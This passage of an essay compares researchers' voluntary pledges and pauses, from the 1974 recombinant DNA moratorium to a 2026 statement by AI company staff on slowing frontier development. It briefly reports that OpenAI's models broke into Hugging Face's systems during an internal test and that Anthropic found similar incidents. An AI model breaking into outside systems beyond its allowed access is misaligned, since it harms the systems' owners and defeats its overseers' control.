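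In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* calling for a voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines.

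Several of the signatories worked on recombinant DNA, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. Berg had already postponed an experiment with a tumour virus after other scientists objected. Scientists at other laboratories could therefore see that the signatories were giving something up, which made it more believable that they would keep to the pause.

As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause until the Asilomar meeting in February 1975. Nobody inspected their laboratories, so a secret experiment could have gone unnoticed. But scientists gain little from a result they cannot publish, and publishing would have exposed the breach. The participants at Asilomar agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk. In June 1976 the NIH issued official guidelines, and laboratories that broke them could lose their funding.

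This is probably the best evidence that a pledge by researchers can pass the difference test. Some laboratories were able and eager to do the experiments, and the letter came before any official rule. The government might have acted anyway, but probably not in July 1974. The voluntary pause also only had to last about seven months.

Some scientists broke the rules after they became official. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the material and started again with a certified carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in an unapproved treatment of two patients abroad, and lost federal research grants as a result. These scientists faced much the same temptations from competition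 and ambition as AI researchers do now, but the NIH could penalise them in a way that the organisers of the protein pledge cannot.

### He Jiankui's ethical principles

In November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos with the aim of making the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. As the news spread, *The CRISPR Journal* published "Draft Ethical Principles for Therapeutic Assisted Reproductive Technologies", which He Jiankui had written with four colleagues.

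One of the five principles was that gene editing should be used only for serious disease and never for vanity. HIV is serious, and the twins' father had it. But clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm before fertilisation, so many scientists thought the editing had exposed the girls to risk without a medical need. He Jiankui and his critics could therefore both cite the principle in support of their positions.

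The article did not mention the births. The journal retracted it in February 2019 because the authors had not disclosed clinical work directly relevant to their argument. In December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the use. Most scientists seem to have followed this norm, but one breach was enough to produce the outcome it was meant to prevent. By contrast, a rule against wasting electricity is still useful if a tenth of laboratories ignore it.

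### Why the pause held

The three biological cases differ in ways that help to explain the results.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Embryo editing, 2018 | Protein design, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A small number of specialist laboratories | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Many laboratories and companies, often with public software |
| Common funder | The NIH, for much of the US work | None that controlled the project | None across the field |
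| How others could detect a breach | Published results | Medical records, which are confidential | DNA orders, which suppliers see but colleagues do not |
| Reward for going first | A scientific lead of some months | Worldwide fame, or so He Jiankui may have hoped | Publications and, for companies, products |

The number of laboratories matters most when a single breach of a norm can do serious harm. The chance that no laboratory breaks the norm falls quickly as the field grows, just as the chance that nobody leaks a gated model falls as more people get access. A norm that protected the public in a small field may therefore not protect it in a large one, even if researchers are just as conscientious.

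Protein designers have an advantage over fertility researchers because most still need to order DNA, and suppliers can refuse a suspicious order from anyone, including people who have never heard of the pledge. The signatories' promise to use suppliers that screen orders could help by sending those companies more business. But someone planning to cause harm would look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so getting all suppliers to screen matters more than getting all researchers to promise to prefer those that do.

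### Killer robots and a university in South Korea

AI researchers took two kinds of joint action against autonomous weapons in 2018. In April, 56 of them announced a boycott of one university. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, launched a general pledge at a conference in Stockholm. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

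Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, organised an open letter announcing a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), which had opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. The letter responded to a report in The Korea Times that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms" (Jun, 2018). The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work on its projects until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control."

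The boycott began on 4 April, and KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, responded the next day, according to *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018). Shin said that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and promised that it would not conduct research on the kind of weapons the letter described. The signatories ended the boycott on 9 April.

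The researchers targeted one institution, KAIST, with one demand and one condition for ending the boycott. Most of them probably gave up little, since none of the listed signatories worked at a Korean institution and the boycott lasted less than a week. KAIST had more to lose, because a leading technical university depends on its reputation and foreign partners, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

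Shin heeded the boycott letter, answering it and adopting its wording. It is less clear that the boycott changed any research, and the centre stayed open. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018), KAIST denied ever planning to work on such weapons, although Korean media had reported plans for armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. If the denial was true, KAIST promised only not to do something it had never planned to do.

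KAIST has continued to work on military AI. Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* describes an agreement under which Hanwha Systems, KAIST and other partners would develop AI for air defence, including tools that help commanders choose weapons. KAIST also set up a centre on self-driving military vehicles with Hanwha Aerospace, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. KAIST runs another centre on swarms of military machines, and Asia Business Daily reports that its research includes combat by crewed and uncrewed systems working together.

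None of this proves that KAIST broke its promise. A tool that recommends a weapon can leave the decision to a person, and a vehicle that drives itself need not be armed. But neither KAIST nor the boycotters defined "meaningful human control" or arranged inspections. A commander who has five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation formally has control, but researchers could disagree about whether that control is meaningful.

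Many more people signed the Stockholm pledge, but it put less pressure on any one institution. Most signatories were unlikely to be asked to build weapons, so the promise was easy for them to keep. Military contractors would have had to give up business, but they could decline to sign, as the large companies did with the Safe Face Pledge. Hassabis signed, and was later one of the executives who announced that Google was ending its own commitment on weapons. Ending that commitment does not breach the Stockholm pledge unless Google then supports autonomous weapons, but it makes his signature harder to rely on.

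Both groups hoped to strengthen the case for an international ban. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to continue talks until 2028 without committing to binding rules. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but decisions at the talks need consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Activists say that armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

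A norm among scientists may still have kept some talented people out of weapons work, but nobody has measured how many, or whether military projects hired others instead. The threshold model is also less useful here than it was for the laboratories, because governments that want the weapons do not need most AI researchers to agree, only enough to staff the projects.

### The staff of frontier companies ask for help

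On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that AI systems might soon automate much of AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, and more signed over the following days.

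In the statement, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not promise to slow their own work, turn down projects or resign. As Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the text "does not ask any company to slow down at the moment."

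Berg and colleagues had asked for official guidelines too, but they also called for an immediate pause that applied to their own work. The 2026 signatories did not, citing "intense competitive pressure" and saying that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If that is right, unanimous agreement that AI should slow down would not be enough, because each company would also need to expect its rivals to slow down and be able to check that they had.

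The statement made people's opinions much more visible, so an employee who had worried alone could now see that senior colleagues at rival companies shared the concern. A first-day copy of the list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

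The signatories are not a representative sample. Almost half worked at Anthropic, a company that presents itself as especially concerned with safety. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, so colleagues cannot hold them to the pledge. The statement was also not purely a protest by employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours.

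At least one member of Congress heeded the request. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, announced his support a week later. By November the White House had also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and had backed the idea of independent evaluators inside AI companies, two steps Amodei mentioned in an essay that month. Neither step is a tool for slowing AI development, and their timing does not show that the statement caused them.

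### Pauses in training

Some people thought that the statement had already changed what companies did. Over the summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic did so for several weeks. A commentator known as Roon, who had signed as an OpenAI employee, asked on X whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story?" Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports the remark but also gives a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test and Anthropic had discovered incidents of its own.

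The dates also favour the simpler explanation that the break-in prompted both OpenAI's pause and many of the signatures. OpenAI disclosed the break-in a week before the statement came out. By 30 July, two days after the statement, Altman had said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. The statement may have had the smaller effect of making it easier for the companies to announce pauses.

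Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an incident, put off the pretraining of its upcoming model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei revealed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November. He gave two main reasons, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights, which thieves could copy, and better *alignment*, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic was prepared to extend the delay if necessary.

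The delay is an action by one company, so it is stronger evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice than a signature is. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also published a commitment to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to check that it does this. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and they might be able to check.

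The delay came after the July statement, but that order alone does not show that the statement caused it. Amodei signed the statement and in September wrote an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued for slower progress and pointed to how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. The same worry could have led Amodei to sign in July and to delay training in November. Anthropic also had other reasons to act, since Amodei presented its voluntary steps as a way to show support for the laws the essay proposed. The statement could still have made a delay easier to defend to staff and investors, but the public record does not settle how much it mattered.

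Amodei has a theory of how one company's restraint could spread. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and he calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible, and it would help with the prisoner's dilemma because a company that behaved well would gain staff as well as lose time. But the evidence is the testimony of a chief executive with an interest in the answer. The mechanism may also work better for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a safety report, than for giving up six weeks in a race.

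Six weeks is very short by the standards of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

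The delay would matter more if competitors followed. In the threshold model, Anthropic has moved first, and another company might follow if it needs only one predecessor. Researchers could record when OpenAI, Google and Meta start their next large training runs, and whether any of them postpones one without an incident to explain it. They would need the companies' original schedules to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."
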